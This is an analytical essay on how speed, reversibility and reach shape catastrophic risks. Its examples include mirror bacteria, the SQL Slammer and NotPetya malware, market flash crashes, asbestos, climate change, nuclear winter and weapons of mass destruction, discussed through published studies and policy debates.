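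Trial and error therefore needs failures that people can survive, notice and correct. The Comet crashes met all three conditions. They killed 56 people, but everyone else survived and could learn from them. Nobody could overlook the crashes, and engineers could redesign the aircraft. CFCs were in use for more than fifty years before anyone saw the hole in the ozone layer, so the damage went unnoticed for most of that time. People have noticed the harm from PFAS but cannot undo much of it.

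Monitoring can restore one of these conditions. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of another gas, CFC-11, had been rising although countries had reported almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Almost thirty years after the Montreal agreement took effect, it still depended on people finding and correcting mistakes.

Where the three conditions hold, Wildavsky is right that demanding proof in advance would make people less safe. Bostrom is right that nobody can learn from a failure that nobody survives, but that is almost true by his definition, and it doesn't rule out learning from smaller failures along the way or from separate parts of the problem. Physicists used the Oak Ridge accelerator to learn about burning nitrogen without any risk to the atmosphere. The harder disagreement is over technologies whose worst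 failure nobody can yet estimate. Someone has to judge whether a trial is survivable before it takes place, and demanding certainty about that would bring back the paralysis Wildavsky complained of.

### When caution causes the permanent loss

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, turned the economists' result into a rule for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. For example, they might delay a dam and give up the income it would have earned in the meantime. He proposed a separate rule for possible catastrophes, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case.

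He also warned that delay and regulation can cause irreversible losses of their own. Suppose a flood will drown a village during the first period unless the region builds the dam at once. Waiting for the survey is otherwise worth 36 more than building at once, so the region should build if losing the village counts for more than 36. A rule against any action that might do irreversible harm would forbid both building and waiting. Weaker versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, avoid this problem, and Sunstein (2002) considered them sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*.

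Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how a precaution can become hard to reverse. The country shut its last three reactors in April 2023, and their owners began dismantling them, which makes a restart more expensive each year. Economists who studied the earlier closures concluded that the coal burned in place of nuclear fuel had caused extra deaths from air pollution. Supporters of the closures can point to the risk of an accident and to waste that stays radioactive for many thousands of years. Both choices can cause permanent losses, so judging between them requires comparing the size and likelihood of those losses.

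### Mirror life

In the case of mirror life, fairly little seems to be lost by waiting, and a mistake could be permanent. Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning that, like hands, they do not match their mirror images. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once, but scientists might one day build one in a laboratory. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts this 10 to 30 years away. Most of the experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 thought it would take decades at least, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025).

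Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

The concern about mirror bacteria begins with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly leak through the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead, in people, other animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many of the single-celled organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

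Mirror bacteria would find less to eat, since most sugars and proteins would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* can live on them. Engineers could also give mirror bacteria the ability to digest ordinary glucose.

Adamala and colleagues considered several ways to undo a release of mirror bacteria and found them all inadequate. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect some people and some fields, but nobody could apply them to every soil and sea where the bacteria were spreading and evolving. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a substance found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. It would also be fairly easy to remove on purpose once a mirror bacterium existed. The published method would be as hard to take back as the bacteria, and other laboratories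 could copy it and leave the safeguard out.

They saw few benefits to weigh against this. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make such molecules without a living cell. The British experts were less sure, noting that chemists cannot yet make some of the most promising molecules in quantity and that a mirror organism might be able to. They also thought a mirror bacterium might be a poor parasite, because its molecules would not fit those of its host. They expected some existing antibiotics to cure an infected patient, but not to clear mirror bacteria from an ecosystem. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* is less encouraging. In its computer simulations, antibiotics bound more weakly to mirror targets.

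The main dissent concerns whether mirror bacteria could compete in the wild. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) used mathematical models of bacteria competing for food in closed and open systems. The results suggested that a shortage of usable nutrients and competition from established species would severely limit mirror life. In May 2026 its abstract described widespread establishment as "highly unlikely", but by June a revised version said only that mirror life "might face severe limitations".

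Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, replied in July that this conclusion depended on how the models treated death. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a pond multiply and die at a rate of 1.0 a day, while a mirror strain that finds less food multiplies at only 0.4. If viruses and predators account for 0.8 of the ordinary death rate and cannot harm the mirror strain, it dies at 0.2 a day and spreads. If all the deaths instead come from causes that affect any cell, such as being washed away, the mirror strain also dies at 1.0 a day and disappears. Most of the models in the main text made the second assumption. When one model included a predator that ate only natural bacteria, mirror bacteria could invade.

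The reply seems right about the models, because viruses and predators kill a large share of the bacteria in seawater, soil and living bodies, but it does not show that an invasion is likely. Several of those who wrote it had also signed the 2024 warning, and they accept that the likelihood depends on the place and the strain. A barrier that works in nutrient-poor water would also offer little protection if mirror bacteria could live in animals and keep returning to the water from them.

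Scientists can study much of this without creating a mirror organism. *Microbial Primer*, a short review of mirror bacteria, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, since the mismatch would be the same as for mirror bacteria on ordinary nutrients. Researchers could also test which predators, immune responses and antibiotics depend on handedness. The British experts thought many of the risks would stay unknown unless mirror life were created. If they are right, these experiments will reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. The experiments still have a large advantage over a trial with the organism itself, because there might be no chance to run a second one.

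No group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the scientists behind the original warning wrote in Think Global Health that self-restraint would not be enough and governments needed to act. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on "red lines", and the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life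 Policy Working Group* has been drafting recommendations on where to draw them.

Drawing those lines is difficult because useful research leads part of the way to a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues would let work on individual mirror molecules continue but prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, written for the European Commission in October 2026, places mirror ribosomes between the molecules and the organism. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a mirror version could make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Governments could ban mirror ribosomes now and lift the ban if later experiments were reassuring. By Sunstein's argument, they would still have to take into account the patients who might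 have needed those drugs during the ban.

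## When does speed make harm worse?

Whether a harm counts as fast depends on how long people need to notice it, decide on a response and carry it out. Governments can spend years deciding what to do about mirror ribosomes because a mirror cell is probably at least a decade away. They would have much less time after a release of mirror bacteria, which might multiply faster than officials could agree on a response.

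If a harm doubles every day and people take ten days to respond, it grows to 2^10, or 1,024, times its original size before they respond. If it doubles every ten days, it only doubles in that time. In general, a harm that doubles every t days grows by a factor of 2^(d/t) during a delay of d days.

| Harm doubles every | Growth in 5 days | Growth in 10 days | Growth in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32 times | 1,024 times | About a million times |
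| 10 days | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 100 days | 1.04 times | 1.07 times | 1.15 times |

Responding in five days instead of ten prevents 97% of a harm that doubles daily, but only 29% of one that doubles every ten days. The same formula applies over years, so a harm that doubles every decade grows about a thousandfold if people take a century to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that progress may bring faster threats but also faster ways of responding to them.

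### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

On 25 January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer began attacking computers that ran Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, and it reached at least 75,000 in all. The 2001 worm Code Red infected more machines, about 359,000, but that number took about 37 minutes to double as the worm spread.

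The Code Red worm had to contact each target and wait for an answer, while Slammer fit into a single 404-byte packet that an infected machine could send to random addresses without waiting for a reply. A worm that starts on one machine needs about 16 doublings to reach 75,000. At their early rates, Code Red would take about ten hours to do this and Slammer a little over two minutes, although Slammer soon slowed down because it clogged the network.

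Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. They were also lucky that Slammer used a channel little else needed. If it had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the team's later article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that it disrupted Bank of America's cash machines and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

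Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic, since no administrator could respond in the minutes available. But Microsoft had released a repair about six months before the infection, and machines that had it were safe.

### Two failures on the stock market

An exchange can pause trading, as one did for five seconds on 6 May 2010, during the "flash crash". The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These times come from the official account, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

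| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before recovering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010). A fund's selling program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. The program sold faster because many traders were passing the same contracts back and forth that afternoon, which increased trading volume without meaning there were more buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who acted as middlemen never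 held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the sale. High-frequency traders, the fastest of these middlemen, kept trading in their usual pattern as prices fell.

The five-second pause in E-mini trading was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong. It probably helped because it stopped sales while still letting new buy orders arrive. But it covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which they could do because a trade is a record of who owes what.

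On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders accidentally activated it. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, the old program no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders to the market and turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

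Knight Capital's trading error unfolded slowly enough for people to stop it. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alarms. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not automatically stop trading. Technicians then looked for the cause while the servers kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those run the old program too. Someone with the authority to disconnect the servers before finding the cause, much as Waymo stopped freeway driving, could have prevented most of the loss. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

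### Have the safeguards worked?

An SEC rule of November 2010 already required brokers to have controls against this kind of error. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. Knight had limits, but they depended on somebody watching a screen, which is a weak defence against losses of $10 million a minute.

Exchanges also have market-wide "circuit breakers", which halt all trading after a large fall. These existed in 2010 but did not halt trading during the flash crash, because the Dow fell by about 9% and the rules then required a fall of 20% after 2:30 p.m. Perkins Coie's *Understanding Circuit Breakers, Our New Reality, in the Time of COVID-19* (2020) notes that the SEC approved new rules in 2012. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. Regulators also limited how far the price of a single security can move within a few minutes.

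The new market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Westlaw Journal (2020) reports that on three of those days prices rose slightly after the halt and then fell even lower. On the fourth, the index still closed more than 5% down. According to Investment Executive, the World Federation of Exchanges found that the halts generally reduced selling pressure and steadied prices, but also that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The federation is not a neutral judge, because it represents the exchanges that run the breakers.

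South Korea has halted trading more often. It stops trading for 20 minutes when an index has fallen by 8%, does so again at 15%, and closes the market for the day at 20%, as Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains. A fall in the market triggered the first stage on 28 July 2026. The main index fell by more than 8% again the next day, causing the year's eighth halt, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Another halt followed on 15 October, and Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes how it worked.

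A circuit breaker can also make a fall in stock prices worse if traders rush to sell before it halts trading. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. On the breaker's last day in use, the market reopened after a 15-minute halt and within minutes fell far enough to end trading for the day.

Circuit breakers work best when prices fall because buyers are briefly missing, as in May 2010. A pause gives buyers time to return. In 2020 and 2026, investors were selling because of a pandemic, oil prices and doubts about spending on artificial intelligence, none of which a 20-minute halt could change.

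### Are the fastest crashes cascades?

Some market crashes end before a person could react. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 cases from 2006 to 2011 in which a share price moved by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, changing at least ten times in the same direction. The statistical pattern of the crashes changed at a duration of about 0.65 seconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. They inferred that below this duration the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which only computers set prices.

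In one model of the crashes, trading programs have to be simple to be very fast, so they have few strategies to choose from. If there are fewer strategies than traders, many programs use the same one and buy or sell together. The typical price swing then grows in proportion to the number of traders rather than its square root, so with 100 times as many traders, swings become 100 times as large instead of ten. On this account, a crash is a very fast cascade in which a price change prompts many small orders, which change the price again.

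In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), Braun, Fiegen and colleagues examined 5,529 mini crashes and upward spikes from 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, a single order moved the quoted price by at least 0.5%. A person could have placed that order, whereas programs reacting to one another should have moved prices in many small steps. The order need not have been very large if few other orders were waiting. Goldman Sachs shares, which had many gaps between the prices on offer, had 124 of these events in 2008, while Apple's, which had few gaps, had nine.

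Their records were accurate only to the second, which was too coarse to show faster reactions. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used much finer records for 100 shares in each of 2014 and 2021. They again found that single large jumps were common. The gap between buying and selling prices also tended to widen before an event, which suggests traders had already withdrawn orders. They think a shortage of orders explains many of the events but do not rule out other causes.

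The evidence now favours Braun and colleagues' explanation for most of these crashes, although a large minority remain unexplained. Programs may also have withdrawn many of the missing orders. Whatever the cause, 1.5 seconds is too short for a person to intervene, but the cause does matter for prevention. More varied programs would help against chain reactions, while a cap on how far one order can move a price would help when few orders are waiting.

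These events also show why speed should not be treated as a measure of harm. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (2017) reports about a dozen of them a day in the American stock market. Each directly affected a single share, and many traders had stopped keeping track of them.

### Harm that takes decades to appear

A slow harm gives people more time to respond, but only once they know about it. Suppose an industry exposes 1,000 workers to a dangerous dust in its first year and 5% more each year after that, and the disease takes 30 years to appear. When the first workers fall ill, the industry has already exposed about 66,000 people. If a government bans the dust that same day, new cases will still appear for another 30 years, rising in number for most of that time.

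Builders and shipyards valued asbestos because it resists fire, but mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, usually appears several decades after exposure. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and mesothelioma was still killing more than 2,000 people a year there in the 2020s. Many older schools and hospitals still contain asbestos, because removing it is expensive and can release the fibres.

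The delay explains only part of this. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the dust's effects on workers' lungs in 1898, and a government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Some manufacturers suppressed later evidence. Because most victims fell ill long after exposure, the companies also had more time to dispute the cause.

Scientists predicted carbon dioxide's effect on the climate long before anybody could observe it. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the gas in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. He was not alarmed, partly because he expected a doubling to take thousands of years at the rate people were then burning coal. The world now emits more than twenty times as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as it did then. In 1995, 99 years after his calculation,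 the UN's climate panel first concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. By then, fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, as they still do. Asbestos users could usually switch to another material, but replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding power stations, vehicles, heating systems and steelworks.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised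 from untarred roads. Today, cities are built around cars, and millions of people could not get to work without them.

Collingridge proposed making mistakes easier to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. A decision is correctable if people can quickly discover that it was wrong and change it at low cost. He advised decision-makers to keep looking for evidence against their own choices, to keep alternatives available, and to avoid projects that are very large, take many years to build or require most of the money at the start.

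Suppose a country expects to need ten units of new electricity supply. One large power station would supply all ten at a cost of 10, while ten small stations would cost 1.2 each, or 12 in total. If the country turns out to need only six units, it can stop after six small stations, having spent 7.2. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of needing only six units is above about 42%.

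One criticism is that the dilemma exaggerates how little people know about a technology early on. Deane and Arrhenius both described serious effects decades before governments acted, so better knowledge would not have been enough without someone who had the power and motive to use it. The dilemma can also exaggerate how hard a technology is to change later. Car makers designed engines around leaded petrol from the 1920s, but governments forced a change from the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. By the time the change came, two generations of children had breathed the lead.

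Other critics reject the division into an early and a late stage. Supporters of constructive technology assessment, an approach developed in the Netherlands in the 1980s, argue that people shape a technology throughout its development, and that users and critics should take part while designs are still changing. The philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek added in 2019 that a technology can change the values people judge it by. People who have grown used to cameras everywhere may no longer see a loss of privacy that would once have troubled them.

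These criticisms show that the dilemma is a tendency rather than a law, and they leave Collingridge's remedy largely intact. But the remedy is weaker against fast harms because correcting a decision takes time. Owners of machines infected by Slammer could clean them, but not before the worm had spread. People have to set up the correction for such fast harms beforehand, as an exchange does when it programs a pause in trading.

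### Speed, visibility and dependence

A fast harm is manageable if people, or machines they have set up, can detect it at once and stop its source with little loss. The worst fast harms come from systems whose shutdown would itself do serious harm, because the damage grows while people decide whether to switch them off. A slow harm is manageable if it is visible and its source is easy to replace. The worst slow harms stay hidden while more and more people come to depend on the source, as with carbon dioxide.

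A harm can also stay hidden for a long time and then happen very quickly. Knight's faulty program sat unused for years before it lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Moore and colleagues warned of something worse, a worm that spreads in ten minutes and then goes dormant. They thought people might need hours or days to identify such an attack and might never find many of the infected machines, which could do damage at any later time. An automatic stop would have nothing to detect while the worm was dormant, and once it acted there might be no time to find the machines. Switching off all the machines would also do serious harm if hospitals and banks relied on them by then. The remaining defences are measures taken before anyone sees a problem, such as repairing known flaws promptly, removing old code and keeping a separate system that can take over.

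## Which weapons have effects beyond the place where they are used?

Most weapons have a target, though the Slammer worm attacked random internet addresses. Some weapons harm people far beyond their target. Weapons also differ in how many people can use them. Almost any adult can fire a rifle, but only a few governments can build and launch a nuclear missile, so preventing its use means influencing those governments.

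| Weapon | Reach of one use | Speed | Reversibility | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | People within range | Seconds | None after a death | One |
| Nuclear missile | One city, or the world's climate if many burn | About 30 minutes between Russia and the United States | Buildings yes, lives no | Thousands to build it, a few to launch it |
| Anthrax | People who breathe in the spores | Usually days until symptoms | Early treatment works, but spores can last decades in soil | One expert or a large programme |
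| Smallpox | Potentially worldwide | About two weeks until symptoms, then from person to person | Vaccination can end an outbreak | A small team that has the virus |
| Self-spreading malicious software | Any vulnerable computer it can contact | Minutes to hours | Usually high if backups survive | A small team |

Anthrax and smallpox are both biological weapons, but anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, all from spores in the post. Smallpox does spread between people, and it killed some 300 million in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it.

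### The weapons that kill the most people

Small arms are guns that one person can carry and fire, such as pistols and assault rifles. Boo and Hideg estimated in *Broken Ambitions* (2024) that about 580,000 people died violently in 2021, about 45% of them by firearms. That is roughly 260,000 people, or over 700 a day (Global Issues, *Over 700 a day dying from small arms fire*, 2023). The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945, so guns killed more people in 2021 than nuclear weapons have killed in war.

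The worldwide figure leaves out suicides, which the official US count includes. Guns killed 44,447 people in the United States in 2024, 5% fewer than in 2023, although gun suicides reached a record, according to HealthDay's *US gun suicides hit record high even as firearm deaths decline overall* (2026). The worldwide figure is also partly an estimate. Boo and Hideg needed a homicide count for each country in each year from 2015 to 2021. They had none from any source in 29% of cases, and filled many of these gaps with regional averages.

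Small Arms Survey's *Global Violent Deaths (GVD)* database has no data after 2021, and wars have since become deadlier for civilians. In *Remarks for the Open Debate of the United Nations Security Council*, Ebo (2025) reported that the UN recorded at least 48,000 civilian deaths in conflicts in 2024, 40% more than the year before. Small arms caused up to 30% of civilian deaths in some conflict areas.

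A bullet's effect is local, but the gun can be moved elsewhere and last for decades. Kofi Annan, a former UN secretary-general, said small arms could well be the world's real "weapons of mass destruction". UN News' *From Libyan deserts to 3D-printed guns* (2026) reports that weapons looted during and after Libya's 2011 war later turned up in Niger, Burkina Faso and Nigeria, some with extremist groups. Old guns still need new ammunition, so governments can also limit their use by controlling the ammunition supply.

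### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction?

Annan was stretching an official term. In August 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments listed the weapons that lay outside its work: atomic explosives, weapons made from radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. While the commission was deciding what to exclude, the American adviser Franklin Lindsay suggested a definition based on results. According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, his definition covered any invention that could kill and destroy as much as "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake".

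The two definitions give different results when applied to real attacks. In March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night with ordinary incendiary bombs and killed about 100,000 people. A fleet of bombers might well qualify under Lindsay's test, but it is not on the UN's list. The list includes sarin, a nerve gas that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack killed 14 people and injured thousands, and the gas dispersed within hours.

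The category therefore combines weapons with very different reach. A nuclear war could affect every country, while a chemical attack stays near its source. Biological weapons include anthrax as well as smallpox, which spreads from person to person. *Weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, an entry on a website about word origins, draws on its writer's experience in arms control at the Pentagon in the early 1990s. He and his colleagues discouraged the term because they considered nuclear weapons "orders of magnitude more destructive" than the others. The term is still useful in treaties because it can cover weapons that nobody has invented yet. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses it to ban all such weapons from orbit.

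### Blast, fire and the world's harvests

The blast from a nuclear bomb is local. The Hiroshima bomb released energy equal to about 15 kilotons of TNT and destroyed roughly 13 square kilometres. The distance at which a blast can knock down a building grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so a 100-kiloton bomb has 6.7 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb but destroys only about 3.5 times the area, or 46 square kilometres. Radioactive fallout can travel hundreds of kilometres, but the heaviest contamination stays fairly close to the explosion.

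Smoke could have a much wider effect. In the 1980s, scientists warned that burning cities might send enough soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, to block sunlight around the world. They called the result "nuclear winter". In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated its effect on the food supply. They used a climate model to calculate how six amounts of soot, each from a war lasting one week, would change sunlight, temperature and rain. They fed the results into models of four major crops and of ocean fishing, and worked out how many people each country could feed if international food trade stopped. Three of the six cases are below.

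| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Russia against the United States and its allies | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest case, the world's crops would yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger fall than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, they would yield about 90% fewer calories after three or four years. Hunger would kill about nine times as many people as the bombs in the first case and about fifteen times as many in the other two. Most of the people who starved would live in countries that no bomb had hit.

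The estimated deaths depend on how people use and share food as well as on the climate. The figures in the table assume that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. If they ate all of that grain, wasted no food and shared supplies equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, though few people would expect such cooperation after a nuclear war.

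Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower air within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's estimates with those of Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predicted less soot and less spread. Reisner's team worked at Los Alamos, which designs American nuclear weapons, and simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta. Critics at universities objected that the suburb contained too little fuel to represent a dense city.

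Xia and colleagues point out that smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere and circled the Earth. This shows that the process is real, but not how a bombed city would burn. The fires also sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that severe cooling would discredit, since a country that struck first would starve along with its enemy. This is a good reason for outsiders to check the laboratories' models, but it doesn't establish how high the smoke would rise.

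The most thorough recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did no modelling of its own and left out fallout. Its committee thought that scientists could simulate the climate fairly well once they knew how much soot was in the air, but that they knew much less about the earlier and later steps, such as which weapons governments would use, how modern cities would burn and how trade would respond. The uncertainty accumulates from step to step. The National Academies noted that arsenals are far smaller than in the 1980s. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's, because they assumed each side would hold back half its stockpile. A UN scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

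Despite this uncertainty, nuclear weapons can be compared with guns by expected deaths per year. If a war between Russia and the United States would kill five billion people, its expected yearly toll is higher than that of guns as long as its probability is above about 1 in 19,000 a year. If soot killed no one and the war caused only the 360 million direct deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,400. Eighty years without such a war cannot show that the risk is below either threshold, because even a yearly risk of 1 in 1,400 would leave a 94% chance of avoiding one for that long. Nuclear weapons can therefore be the greater danger even though guns have killed more people in nearly every year on record.

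### A weapon that spread past its target

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program now called NotPetya. They had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes, and sent NotPetya out through the program's updates. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in March. It also collected passwords from each infected machine and tried them on others, so one unpatched computer could give it access to many patched ones.

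NotPetya spread abroad through the internal networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which handles nearly a fifth of the world's containers, had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Its staff could rebuild the directory controlling network access only because a power cut in Ghana had kept one copy offline during the attack. The American drug maker Merck lost hundreds of millions of dollars, hospitals in Pennsylvania postponed operations, and the program even infected Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

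NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because its makers had left no working way to unlock the files. Victims with good backups recovered anyway, and Maersk rebuilt most of its network in about ten days.

Designers can make software that spreads widely but does damage in only one place. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, had infected about 100,000 computers by 2010, but it did physical damage only where it found the equipment that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges. Most other victims lost little more than the time it took to remove it. NotPetya had no such restriction, so every computer it could enter was in effect a target.

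### Could small groups gain the power of states?

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that the twenty-first century's most dangerous technologies would be genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). All three might produce things that copy themselves. One robot can become many, he wrote, whereas a bomb "is blown up only once".

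Joy also noted that a country needed rare materials and closely guarded information to build a nuclear weapon, and that chemical and biological weapons usually took a large programme. He thought the new technologies would not require rare materials or big facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would give extreme individuals a power that had belonged to states. He proposed that people give up some lines of research.

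John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the social researcher Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They thought he extended a technology's path into the future as if society would not react to it. They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that families would soon heat their homes and power their cars with uranium. They also recalled Thomas Malthus, who calculated in the eighteenth century that by 2000 the population could grow 256-fold while food production grew only ninefold. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

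Brown and Duguid also argued that nothing copies itself without a suitable environment, and people can change that environment. Vaccination and clean water deprive a germ of hosts, and computer owners can disconnect from a network. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. The connections that carry a threat also help people trace it and share remedies. Brown and Duguid accepted that accidents and attacks could do serious damage, but thought the destruction of all society was a far larger step. They warned that exaggerated fear could also do harm, for example by making civil liberties seem expendable.

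The record since then is mixed. Nobody has built a self-copying nanomachine, but machines now hold real conversations, which Brown and Duguid also doubted would happen soon. Joy thought that copying inside computers could at worst disable a machine or a network. NotPetya disabled machines and networks, which was enough to stop work in ports and hospitals.

In biology, there is evidence on both sides. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but published facts were not enough: when it sprayed anthrax over Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless strain and hurt nobody. By 2017, however, a small team of experts in Canada had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post. The work cost about $100,000 and needed no state programme.

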